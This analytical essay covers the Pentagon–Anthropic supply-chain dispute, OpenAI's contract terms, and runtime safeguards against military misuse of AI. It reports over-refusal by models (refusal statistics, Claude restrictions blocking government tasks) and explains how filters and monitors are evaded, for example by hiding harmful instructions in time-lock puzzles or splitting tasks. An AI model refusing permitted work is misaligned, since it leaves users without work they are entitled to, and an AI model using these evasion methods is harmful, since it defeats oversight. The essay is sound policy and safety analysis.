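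Poisoning is a more serious worry than the off-switch. Nobody can read a model's parameters the way an engineer reads source code, and testers who prompt a model can miss behaviour that appears only in response to a rare phrase or date. These limits apply to every supplier's models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box". It did not claim that its audit of the Anthropic software already in use had found anything malicious. By the government's own account, Anthropic differed from other suppliers in that the Department no longer trusted it.

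### Two laws, two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws at once. A supplier can challenge a designation under the older law in an ordinary federal trial court. The newer law is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It gives a company 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, according to Hickey (2026) in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*. Anthropic filed a case in each court on 9 March.

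| | First designation | Second designation |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Northern District of California (Judge Lin) | D.C. Circuit (Judges Katsas, Rao and Henderson) |
| What decided the case | No sign that Anthropic would secretly sabotage Claude | Doubt that the Department could rely on Claude in operations |
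| Finding on free speech | The government retaliated against public criticism | The government responded to a refused contract term |
| Finding on notice | Anthropic had no chance to respond beforehand | Anthropic had prompt notice and a fair chance to contest |
| Result | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Lawful, by 2 to 1 (25 September 2026) |

The older law targets adversaries who might "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. Lin read this as covering covert acts, and a company that argues openly over a contract is not acting covertly. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. Michael's memo cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for raising its risk level.

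The procedure was also flawed. The law allows a designation only if less intrusive measures would not be enough, and the record contained no evidence that anyone had considered one. The Department's rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's order that military contractors drop all business with Anthropic.

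Lin also doubted that officials believed their own warning. In April, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model the company was offering for defensive cybersecurity. News reports said the National Security Agency, part of the Department, had begun using Mythos. After the ruling, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government would probably appeal.

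The D.C. Circuit had been more cautious from the start. In April, a three-judge panel refused to suspend the second designation while the case was pending, in an order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The United States was then at war with Iran. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage wartime supply.

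In September, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the designation. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports two facts behind the decision. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users wanted. Anthropic and the Pentagon had also disagreed over whether the contract barred Claude's use in a military operation already under way overseas. The majority concluded that keeping Claude in the Department's systems was a security risk. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

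The wording of the two laws explains part of the difference. The 2018 law covers "any person", not only an adversary, and includes anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product. A restriction that a supplier builds in openly fits "otherwise manipulate" more easily than it fits "subvert". But Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) argued that Congress had designed the 2018 law, too, to stop "intentional sabotage by hostile, anti-American actors".

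The judges also focused on different risks. Lin looked for signs that Anthropic would betray the Department and found none. The majority considered whether Claude might fail in use, which can happen even when the supplier is honest. On free speech, however, the two courts interpreted the same events in opposite ways, and the statutes don't explain that disagreement.

The majority treated restrictions built into Claude as part of the risk. This puts suppliers in a difficult position, because training the model is their only technical means of enforcing a restriction on a network they can't see into. The evidence that built-in restrictions add to the risk looks thin, at least in the San Francisco case. The refusals that the government kept citing there came from the ordinary commercial Claude at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, not from the government version that the military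 used.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach by the government" and saw no evidence of malice. Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", and Katsas worried that it was unpredictable. Both descriptions are fair, but they also apply to every large language model the Department might buy instead of Claude.

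On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same panel or the full court. Its lawyers argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). They also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice that Congress requires. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the petition's broader warning that US companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

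The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. The prediction rests on only three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings for the executive.

Both rulings stand for now. The Department can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work on those systems. It cannot rely on Hegseth's wider order to stop a contractor from using Claude in unrelated business, and other federal agencies cannot use Trump's order as a reason to drop Claude.

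### OpenAI and "minimal refusal rates"

OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" with exceptions, most of which follow existing law closely. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". Whether he was right depends on how well OpenAI's filters work, but the Department also seems to have wanted a model that would rarely refuse.

The evidence is a contract document, labelled P00003, that The Intercept obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. It expands the 2025 prototype deal and lists what OpenAI was to deliver, including "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models for national security use that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate document that OpenAI and the government signed on 6 February 2026 indicates that OpenAI agreed to the contents of P00003 that day.

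Both sides deny that the phrase was in the final contract. OpenAI's spokesperson said the Department had proposed it in an earlier draft and agreed to take it out after OpenAI rejected it. A Department spokesperson said the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI.

However, the government's account changed. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that this was the signed version, then withdrew that within hours, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. Days later the lawyer said it was not the final version and promised to provide the correct one, but gave no date. The 27 February agreement for classified networks has a section with the same heading, but the government blacked out the section's entire text.

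The denials may well be true. Large contracts go through many drafts, and an agency can send out the wrong file. The Intercept isn't a neutral party, because it is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the reversals came from the government's own lawyer. In both accounts the Department asked for such a model, since OpenAI itself says the phrase came from that request. It is unclear whether OpenAI gave the Department something similar in other words.

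Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that "minimal refusal" probably means "little or no safeguards". The Department may instead have wanted only a model that doesn't refuse ordinary military work, much as the disease-control agency needed one that would answer its questions. A single refusal rate can't distinguish between these aims, because a refused question about artillery maintenance counts the same as a refused request to follow a protester. A contract could set separate refusal targets for permitted and forbidden requests, so that a customer could ask for fewer false refusals without asking for the limits to be removed.

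Hegseth's January order covers any contract through which the Department buys AI services, so Google and xAI are under the same rule as OpenAI. Neither company can expect to get Anthropic's two exclusions into a new contract unless Hegseth makes an exception. They can still negotiate for the kind of wording OpenAI obtained, which sets limits within a general permission for lawful use.

### What else a government can do

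A government that wants to escape a use restriction has several other options, and they reach different kinds of supplier.

The US government can use a patented invention or a copyrighted work without the owner's permission. Under 28 U.S.C. 1498, the owner can sue for "reasonable and entire compensation" in the Court of Federal Claims, but cannot get an order to stop the use. A contractor working for the government with its authorisation or consent has the same protection. The same court generally hears claims for breach of a government contract, and the remedy is normally money. Owning the copyright in a model is useful mainly because the owner may be able to get an injunction against every downstream user, but that advantage disappears when the user is the US Army. If a unit kept running the drone detector after its licence had ended, the developer could at most claim money.

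The statute excuses copying, but it doesn't require a supplier to hand anything over or anyone to train a new version. It is most useful when the government already has the model's parameters, as with an open-weight model or a copy installed on the government's own network. It gives no access to a model that runs only on the supplier's computers.

Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the President require companies to accept defence orders and fill them ahead of others. The law was written with goods like steel in mind, and it is doubtful how far it applies to a company's conditions of use. The Commerce Department's rules let a firm turn down an order if the buyer won't meet its regularly established terms of sale, or if the order is for something it doesn't supply. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was such a term, and that a Claude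 retrained to drop its refusals was a product it had never supplied. Hegseth did not carry out the threat, so no court has had to decide whether those arguments hold.

The government's simplest option is to buy from someone else, and nobody disputes its right to do so. Anthropic's lawyers open their brief by accepting that the Department may choose its contractors. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) compares the dispute with the one over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to find objects in drone footage. After its employees protested in 2018, Google let its Maven contract run out, and the Pentagon continued the programme with other companies. Likewise, if the supplier of the rescue detector refused to sell to an army unit, the unit could download YOLO11n the same day.

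Switching is harder once a system is in daily use. After the designation, the Department's chief information officer gave its branches 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, and trade associations told Lin that their members were having to re-engineer products they sold to the government. A supplier that is hard to replace has leverage for a few months, which also helps explain why officials reacted so strongly to a restriction they had worked under for two years.

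### Who should decide

The case for the government is that voters can remove the people who direct a war but not the people who run a software company. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank founded by former Trump officials, argues that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but may not embed itself in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, similarly wrote in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the Department. Some critics of military AI share the worry. Khlaaf objects to private companies making decisions in warfare that are ultimately the state's responsibility, whether through the guardrails they impose or the targets their software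 recommends.

Anthropic accepts more of the government's authority over military decisions than its opponents suggest. In refusing Hegseth's terms, Amodei wrote that the Department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". He argued only that some uses are beyond what the technology can do safely and that a few can undermine democratic values. On this view, a restriction resembles a crane's load limit. The manufacturer can refuse to sell a crane for lifts it expects to fail without deciding what an army builds.

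The comparison works better for weapons than for surveillance. Claude may be too unreliable to choose targets, but it is probably quite good at reading millions of messages, and the objection to surveillance is about what happens if it succeeds. Anthropic therefore has to rely on its other argument, that the law has not caught up. Elections are also a weaker check on surveillance than on most policies, because voters can't punish a government for a classified programme they have never heard of. But a supplier's moral judgment isn't much of a substitute, since nobody elected Amodei and his successor may think differently.

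"Veto" also poorly describes a term agreed in advance. The Department had worked under the two exclusions since 2024, and it could have ended the arrangement at any time with Anthropic's help. The word better suits the exception by telephone, and the government would have a strong case if Anthropic had insisted on that. Thayer's distinction between declining business and setting conditions on it is also hard to maintain, because a company that may refuse to sell at all can normally say what it is willing to sell.

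In the D.C. Circuit, AFPI filed the only outside brief for the government. Anthropic's supporters included 149 former judges, former heads of the armed services, the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, and employees of OpenAI and Google. Most were concerned with whether the government may punish a supplier for refusing, which is a separate question from who should set the limits. Someone could consistently think that Hegseth was right to want a supplier that set no conditions, but wrong to try to stop everyone else from doing business with Anthropic.

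Congress could set the limits itself, and rules on how the military uses a technology usually go in the annual defence authorisation bill. A statute requiring human control over lethal force would bind the Department whichever model it used, including one it had downloaded for free. It would also give some force to OpenAI's clause on autonomous weapons, which depends on such a rule. A supplier that wanted to hold the Department to that rule would no longer need to defend a restriction of its own.

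## Blocking forbidden requests and actions while the system runs

When a contract forbids a request, only software and staff can stop it before the answer goes out. Amodei mocked OpenAI's safety layer as "theater", which raises the question of how often such a layer stops what it should and how often it stops something else. Data can partly answer this.

### From the account application to the human reviewer

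In customer vetting, the supplier checks who the customer is and what it wants the system for before accepting any requests. The drone service could ask for proof that an applicant runs searches, and turn away a firm that sells targeting software. Vetting suits rules about who may use a system, such as OpenAI's exclusion of the NSA. It is much weaker when a legitimate customer has both permitted and forbidden uses for the system, such as a police force that might use the same account to search for a lost walker and to watch a demonstration.

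The model may then refuse the request. During training, the developer rewards it for declining certain requests, and the refusals become part of its parameters. When The Intercept asked the consumer version of ChatGPT for help in prioritising drone strikes, it replied that it could not "provide a prioritization scheme". Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* that trained refusals stay with the model even on an air-gapped network, while a filter on the supplier's servers restricts only the supplier's own service. Trained refusals can also reflect the politics of the developer's home country. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese-developed models were much more likely to refuse a political request about China than the same request about a foreign or fictional place.

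A model can refuse a request based only on what is in the prompt, and much of the work behind a strike looks like office work. Hussain (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, cites investigations into a US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. The investigations reported that the military's Maven system had included a language model for searching and summarising intelligence reports. It is unclear how much the model was used in that strike, but no filter would flag a request to summarise forty reports as targeting.

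An input classifier checks the request to a model, an output classifier checks the answer, and either can stop the exchange. Some also identify the relevant rule. For example, *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an open-weight classifier, returns a verdict, the policy category that a prompt seems to violate and a confidence score. An application can then block clear cases and send doubtful ones to a larger classifier or a person. A classifier can detect a named protester or a list of targets in text, or a crowd in a city square in drone footage, but it has no information about where the answer goes next.

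Limits on tools close part of that gap. A language model working as an agent acts by calling other programs, for instance to search a database or send a message, and the supplier can decide which ones it may call. A model with no connection to a police photo database can't look anyone up in it, whatever the prompt. Showing the drone service's points only on the supplier's own map is a similar limit. These limits are reliable because they don't depend on judging purpose, but they don't cover the customer's own software.

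An action gate checks each step before it happens. It might allow messages in general but hold one that sends coordinates to an unknown server. A gate has the best chance of recognising an attack, because a command to a weapon is much more specific than a question about a photograph. But it can only check that command if it sits between the model and the weapon, and a supplier rarely controls that part of the system.

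Human reviewers handle cases the software can't decide. For example, a reviewer can call the customer and ask which missing person a flight over a public square was meant to find. This takes minutes or hours, so the review usually happens after the system has answered, unless the supplier holds the request.

A user can split a forbidden task into parts that each look harmless, so a runtime check that assesses each request separately will miss some misuse.

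### OpenAI's design for the Pentagon

OpenAI's cloud service for the Department of War combines several of these stages. OpenAI claims "full discretion" over the software around the model, which it calls its safety stack, and says it will not supply models without guardrails. Engineers with security clearances help the government's users, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop". Besides surveillance and autonomous weapons, the company rules out high-stakes automated decisions. It restated that ban in July 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

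On paper this is a much stronger position than Anthropic's, which could not see a single prompt. But OpenAI's description is an outline. It doesn't say which requests the classifiers block, how often they are wrong, or what happens after an alert. "In the loop" could mean a researcher who must approve sensitive requests, or one who reads a sample of them every Friday. Those are very different safeguards. (Whether the filter really ran on a given request is a further question, which needs its own kind of proof.)

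*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of paperwork from the four AI companies' 2025 prototype deals. Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, told Biddle that the companies' engineers were "working in lockstep" with the Department. Engineers that close to the work are well placed to notice a forbidden use, probably better than any classifier, but it is hard for them to report it because their job is to make the system useful to the people they would be reporting. OpenAI would do better to give the power to stop a use to staff who have no part in building the system.

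The law professor Alan Rozenshtein suggested to The Intercept (2026) that OpenAI and the Department might understand their contract differently. If so, the classifiers could block a request that the Department's lawyers consider permitted, and the two sides would discover the disagreement in the middle of an operation. The easiest remedy is for both sides to review sample requests beforehand and agree on which ones the classifiers should block.

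### Whether a weapon needs the model on board

OpenAI claims that fully autonomous weapons need a model on the device, which is true of some of them. A gun that shoots down incoming missiles has only seconds to react, and a drone whose radio link is jammed can't reach a data centre.

Other attacks leave more time. Modest onboard software can make the constant small corrections needed to keep a drone level and a chosen object in view. Choosing the object is a separate decision, which can often wait for an answer from a model in a distant data centre. Suppose a picture takes two seconds to reach the data centre and the answer takes another three. By then, someone walking at 1.4 metres per second has moved seven metres, while a parked lorry hasn't moved. If no person intervenes between the answer and the strike, the drone and the distant model together are an autonomous weapon system, and the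 UN group's phrase "operating together" describes them well.

So the claim is too strong. Because OpenAI hosts the model, every choice of target would pass through its servers. The pictures would probably arrive at machine speed in a fixed format, and the answers would go to a program instead of a person. A classifier could look for that pattern, but a rescue drone's traffic might look much the same. If OpenAI recognised the weapon, it could cut off the service and prevent further choices of target, but it could not stop a strike already under way.

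An army that wants such a weapon has little reason to build it this way, because it can use a small onboard detector without a radio link or OpenAI's consent. Large models are more likely to be useful earlier, in sorting reports and drawing up lists, where OpenAI's argument about edge devices doesn't apply.

### A permit for every action

Some inventors propose to make an AI system prove its purpose before it does anything. On 14 April 2026, the United States Patent and Trademark Office granted Yong Bok Lee a patent on a gate called NOVACOV, which works roughly like this:

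1. Before deployment, the developer seals a signed record of the agent's permitted logic and registers it in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed.
2. When the agent wants to act, the gate confirms that the record is in the log and that its copy of the log is recent.
3. The gate reduces the request to a short profile, which includes the type of instruction, the timing and a measure of how predictable the text is, and compares this with the sealed record.
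4. It compares the action with a "Mission Identity Template", a machine-readable statement of what the agent is for.
5. It checks the customer's licence tier and whether enough authorised people have signed.
6. If every check succeeds, the gate issues a permit, which the agent needs before it can send anything to a device or a network. Otherwise the gate blocks the action, holds it or refers it to an arbiter.

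The sample permit in the patent lasts five minutes and names one agent, one customer and one mission. A second patent, which the United States Patent and Trademark Office granted a week later, puts the gate at a lower level of the system. The gate can be in the driver that sends work to a chip, in the chip's firmware, or in the hypervisor, the program that divides one computer among several users. This would make the gate harder to bypass for software running above those levels.

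Like Arkin's governor, this gate blocks everything unless there is a positive reason to allow it. The gate stops issuing permits once its copy of the log is too old, so this default works less well for a rescue drone in a ravine with no signal than for a weapon.

The mission check is the part that matters for surveillance and targeting, and it is also the vaguest. The patent describes the template as a tree of intentions, a "temporal purpose vector" and some clauses, but gives no method for deciding whether a particular act fits them. It would be easy to catch the system sending points to a program that isn't on the mission's list. But deciding whether a flight over a square is part of a search takes the same judgement as before, so the gate would need a classifier, which would make errors. The check also depends on somebody declaring the mission truthfully. If the customer falsely writes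 "search and rescue" in the template, the gate will check actions against that false mission.

Neither patent mentions surveillance or reports a test. There seems to be no published trial of such a gate on either forbidden use. A patent office checks whether an invention is new and adequately described, so a patent doesn't show that the gate would stop a police unit.

### How accurate classifiers are

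The best published figures come from a different field, Anthropic's use of classifiers to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the newest version ran silently alongside real customer traffic and flagged 0.05% of it. The previous generation had refused 0.38%.

The old system used one classifier to read requests and another to read answers, while the new classifier judges each answer together with the request that led to it. When hired testers attacked the system, this change cut serious weaknesses from about 0.019 to 0.009 per thousand attempts. It also took 50% more computation, so Cunningham and colleagues added a first classifier that needs less computation and passes only suspicious exchanges to the second. In one version, it passed on about a tenth of the traffic.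 The first classifier can be oversensitive without annoying users because it doesn't refuse anything itself.

In the final version, that first classifier is a linear probe, a small formula applied to numbers that the model computes anyway while it writes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a similar arrangement at Google, where a probe runs first and a larger language model handles the cases whose scores fall between two thresholds.

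Cunningham and colleagues' testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the system and its predecessors, and none found one method that got full answers to all eight test questions from the final version. That is the right thing to measure if the worry is a determined attacker. But the researchers don't report what share of forbidden requests the system catches, which someone would need to know to estimate how much misuse gets through.

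The rate of false alarms is also low partly because hardly any customers ask about nerve agents. False alarms can be much more common with specialist text. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's earlier system wrongly flagged 1.50% of the questions in an easier chemistry test, but 26.05% in an expert one. Larger classifiers did better. Still, military customers routinely send specialist text about weapons, positions and named people, so a supplier should expect a false alarm rate closer to the expert figure until it has measured its own.

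Tests rarely measure how often the same model refuses both harmful and harmless requests. *BioFirewall* (2026), which tests screening for dangerous biological sequences, does. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 82.8% of toxins and 37.6% of harmless sequences, while Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none of either. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave 19 models 15 openly harmful biology prompts that any well-aligned model should refuse, and seven of the models refused between 9% and 73% of the time. All the refusals from Anthropic's models in that test came from a filter outside the model.

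### A hundred forbidden requests in ten million

Even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alerts, because forbidden requests are rare. Suppose a service handles 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are forbidden. If its classifier detects 95% of the forbidden requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the permitted ones, it will produce 95 correct alerts a day and about 50,000 false ones.

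true alerts = 0.95 × 100 = 95

false alerts = 0.005 × 9,999,900 ≈ 50,000

Only one alert in 527 is real. The table holds the detection rate at 95% and varies the false positive rate. The middle rows use Anthropic's two figures for flagged traffic, which is optimistic because nobody has shown that a surveillance classifier could match them. Staff numbers assume one minute per alert and eight-hour shifts.

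| False positive rate | False alerts a day | Alerts for each real one | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50,000 | 527 | 104 |
| 0.38% | 38,000 | 401 | 79 |
| 0.05% | 5,000 | 54 | 11 |
| 0.00095% | 95 | 2 | 1, for about three hours |

For half of the alerts to be real, the classifier could make only about one mistake in 105,000 permitted requests.

How much a false alert matters depends on what the alert triggers. If it only blocks the request, a 0.5% error rate means one legitimate request in 200 is blocked, which most customers would tolerate. If the supplier responds by accusing the customer of breach or closing the account, the same rate is too high without further checks. A supplier can therefore set a low threshold for blocking requests and a much higher one for acting against a customer.

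Counting alerts per account makes repeated misuse much easier to spot. An account that sends 1,000 permitted requests a day will collect about five false alerts, while one that sends 1,000 forbidden requests will collect about 950. Mass surveillance takes many requests, so it should stand out in such a count, but a single request to pick a target won't. These figures also assume that errors are random, which they aren't, and a rescue team that often flies over campsites may set off the crowd filter every day.

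### How models respond to surveillance and military requests

No published test appears to give both a detection rate and a false positive rate for a surveillance or targeting filter run on ordinary traffic. Existing studies measure something narrower, usually whether a model answers a request.

Between March and May 2026, Hussain sent 55 plain requests for help with surveillance to ChatGPT through its free website, without logging in. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of them, or 60%. It helped with six of the seven requests about infrastructure, such as camera networks, but with only two of the seven about automated systems that watch people with little human review. Hussain wrote the prompts to explore a range of outputs, so the 60% is not an estimate of how ChatGPT treats surveillance requests in general. Some of the prompts could also have come from an engineer with an ordinary job.

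The study's results can be used to estimate a detection rate. Hussain had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge whether each answer gave real help, and compared its verdicts with a human's across 110 answers, half of them to a second set of prompts. The disagreements reported under the stricter of two instructions imply that Claude recognised 72 of the 73 helpful answers (99%) and wrongly marked 6 of the other 37 as helpful (16%). This suggests that an output classifier could recognise help with surveillance. But every request in the set concerned surveillance or a related abuse, so the 16% doesn't measure how often a classifier would raise false alarms on ordinary requests, such as those about recipes or homework.

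In *The Dictatorship Eval*, Hall tested five models in March 2026 on 138 scenarios, including mass surveillance and the targeting of critics. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, while Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. This looks like the opposite of Hussain's result, but the difference probably lies mostly in the wording. Hall's direct requests made the repressive purpose plain, while many of Hussain's described a technical task. The two also used different versions of ChatGPT.

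Another part of Hall's test supports this reading. All five models almost always complied when asked to make a routine edit to a program, even though the surrounding code openly served repression. GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in a social credit database, although OpenAI uses social credit as its example of a high-stakes automated decision it prohibits. Hussain recounts a similar case outside the laboratory, in which OpenAI banned accounts linked to China in February 2025 that had used ChatGPT to debug a tool for spotting human rights demonstrations on social media. OpenAI found a pattern of use, which is easier to recognise than the purpose of a single bug fix.

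Hall is undecided about how much models should refuse. A request to "streamline content moderation workflows" may be ordinary administration or part of a repressive system, and a model that refused all such requests would be useless to most public bodies. Hall's more modest proposal is that models should at least take account of the code they are editing. This seems right for surveillance, because it would give a supplier an alert to investigate without stopping the work.

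Research on military requests has mostly measured how often models refuse legitimate questions. For *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) had US Army veterans write 221 realistic questions that a model might classify as unsafe, and put them to 31 public models. DeepSeek R1 answered 66.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 46.6%, GPT-5.2 4.2% and GPT-5 Nano 1.5%. Claude 4.5 Sonnet returned nothing for 12.8%, which FitzGerald and colleagues attribute to filters outside the model. They work for EdgeRunner AI, which develops military models and wants them to refuse nothing, and the veterans chose questions likely to trigger refusals. Even so, a soldier whose model answers only 4.2% of such questions has a fair complaint, and that figure makes the Department's request for "minimal refusal rates" look less sinister.

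How often models refuse depends heavily on the questions. In *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a test on military rules and doctrine, refusals were rare. Qwen 3 Next 80B refused 1.7% of the questions and Claude 4.5 Haiku refused 1.1%. The few refusals tended to concern serious matters, such as when soldiers may open fire or how they should treat detainees, though refusing to explain the rules on detainees protects nobody.

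The DystopiaBench benchmark has 36 escalating scenarios, some on autonomous weapons and some on mass surveillance, and has been run on 42 models, according to AI-Radar's *DystopiaBench*. Its developer, who was seeking money on Manifund for repeated runs, describes it as a test of whether models can be gradually coerced into complying. However, a model could score perfectly by refusing everything. A supplier needs a test with matched pairs, such as a request to trace a missing child's route and a request to trace a protester's, to measure whether a model that catches more forbidden requests also refuses more legitimate ones.

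### What no outside filter can do

Better training will lower these error rates, but there is a theoretical limit on filters that work from outside a model. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, consider a prompt filter that runs much faster than the model and has no access to its parameters. Their main theorem says, roughly:

For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there are a model and a source of harmful prompts for which no filter significantly faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones.

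The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a fixed amount of computing to solve. A harmful instruction can be hidden in a puzzle that the model has enough computing power to solve but the filter doesn't, so the filter can't tell it from noise. A filter as powerful as the model could solve the puzzle too, but the supplier would then need a way to make sure the filter itself worked as intended. A related theorem describes cases in which an output filter can't separate harmful answers from safe ones, even with more computing power than the model.

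Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way, but reply that in cryptography, weaknesses that looked artificial at first have often turned into real attacks. That is a reason for caution about any promise that something "cannot happen", including OpenAI's. The theorem shows that no filtering method works for every possible model, but it doesn't establish how often a given filter fails on Claude or GPT.

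The result also depends on an unproved assumption. Solving the classic time-lock puzzle means squaring a number repeatedly, keeping only the remainder after division by a product of two large primes. Cryptographers believe that using more computers at once cannot speed this up. Anyone who could find the two primes would have a shortcut, so a fast method of factoring, perhaps on a large quantum computer, would break this type of puzzle. No such break seems to have been published, but the assumption remains a conjecture. If it failed, the main theorem would need another kind of puzzle. Ball and colleagues also prove versions that need only one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse, or public-key encryption. Those versions hold against any filter with a practical running time, but they assume a model built to cooperate with the malicious user.

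Ball and colleagues conclude that safety requires access to a model's internals. The probes at Anthropic and Google have some of this access because they read values inside the model as it runs, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. A supplier that hosts its own model, as OpenAI does for the Pentagon, can add such probes. A contractor that resells another company's model over a network usually can't, so it has to filter what goes into and comes out of the model.

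## Locking models, chips and devices against forbidden use

A customer who holds a copy of the model can run it without the supplier's filters, so the supplier has to build the restriction into the parameters, chip or whole device it hands over. Film studios and games companies have long tried to do this with digital rights management (DRM), technical locks that let a copy work only under the supplier's conditions. Their experience applies fairly well to AI.

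### How a digital lock works

Suppose the drone supplier wants its detector to run only on drones it has licensed, and only until the end of the month. It could do this as follows:

1. The supplier encrypts the detector's parameters, which makes the file useless without a key.
2. At the factory, it stores a different secret number in the hardware of each drone.
3. When a customer takes out a licence, the supplier sends the key in a form that only that drone's secret can unlock, together with the conditions of use.
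4. Before each flight, the drone's software compares the conditions with its clock, its position and anything else it can measure.
5. If the conditions hold, the software decrypts the parameters and runs the detector. Otherwise the detector stays locked.

With DRM, the supplier has to guard against the recipient. A customer who owns a drone can take it apart at leisure, and the supplier's restrictions still have to hold. Ordinary encryption only has to guard against outsiders, because the sender wants the recipient to read the message.

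A licence can only set conditions that the drone can measure:

| Condition | What the drone measures | Effect on the rescue team | Effect on the police unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expires after 30 days | Time | Has to renew, perhaps during a search | Has to renew, and the supplier can say no |
| Runs only on named drones | Its own identity | Can't move the detector to a borrowed drone | Can't copy the detector to the rest of its fleet |
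| Stops after 20 flights | A count of flights | May run out in a bad month | Runs out after 20 demonstrations |
| Runs only outside towns | Position | Can't search a collapsed building | Can't film a demonstration in a city |

Only the condition about towns relates to purpose, and it uses location as a rough clue. The others help mainly by forcing the customer to come back to the supplier, who can then ask questions.

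### One extracted copy is enough

If one customer extracts the decrypted parameters, everybody else can use them without a licence. Suppose 5,000 customers hold the detector and each has a 0.1% chance of extracting it. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^5000 ≈ 0.993

or 99.3%. With 50 customers it would be 4.9%. To get the same 4.9% with 5,000 customers, the supplier would need a lock that each of them had only about a one in 100,000 chance of breaking.

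The calculation wrongly assumes that the customers are equally skilled and independent of each other. They all have the same drone, so if the lock has a flaw, many of them can exploit it, and if it has none, perhaps nobody gets in. An intelligence service also has a much better chance than 0.1%. Still, the strength of the lock matters less than the number and ability of the people trying to break it. Meta released its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and it leaked within about a week.

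If a locked detector leaks, the restriction ends for anyone willing to use the leaked copy, whereas a leaked film loses the studio only some of its sales. Some customers, such as contractors with auditors and legal departments, have good reasons to avoid an unlicensed copy, so the lock still affects them, though a licence without a lock would probably have deterred them too.

### What software can hide

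A supplier might hope to scramble the program so thoroughly that nobody could find the key or the parameters inside it. In 2001, Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no scrambling method can do this for every program. Their standard was that the scrambled program should give its holder nothing beyond what somebody could learn by sending it inputs and looking at the outputs. In symbols, for every efficient attacker *A* there should be an efficient simulator *S* that has no code and can only query the program *P*, such that

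|Pr[*A*(scrambled *P*) = 1] − Pr[*S* with queries to *P* = 1]| ≈ 0

The counterexample uses two functions and two long secret numbers, α and β. One function returns β if its input is α, and 0 otherwise. The other takes a program as input, runs it on α, and reports whether the result is β. Anyone who holds the scrambled code can feed the first function into the second and get a "yes". Someone who can only send queries would have to guess α to write a program that passes, and α is too long to guess. So the code for these functions always reveals something that queries don't, however well the supplier scrambles it.

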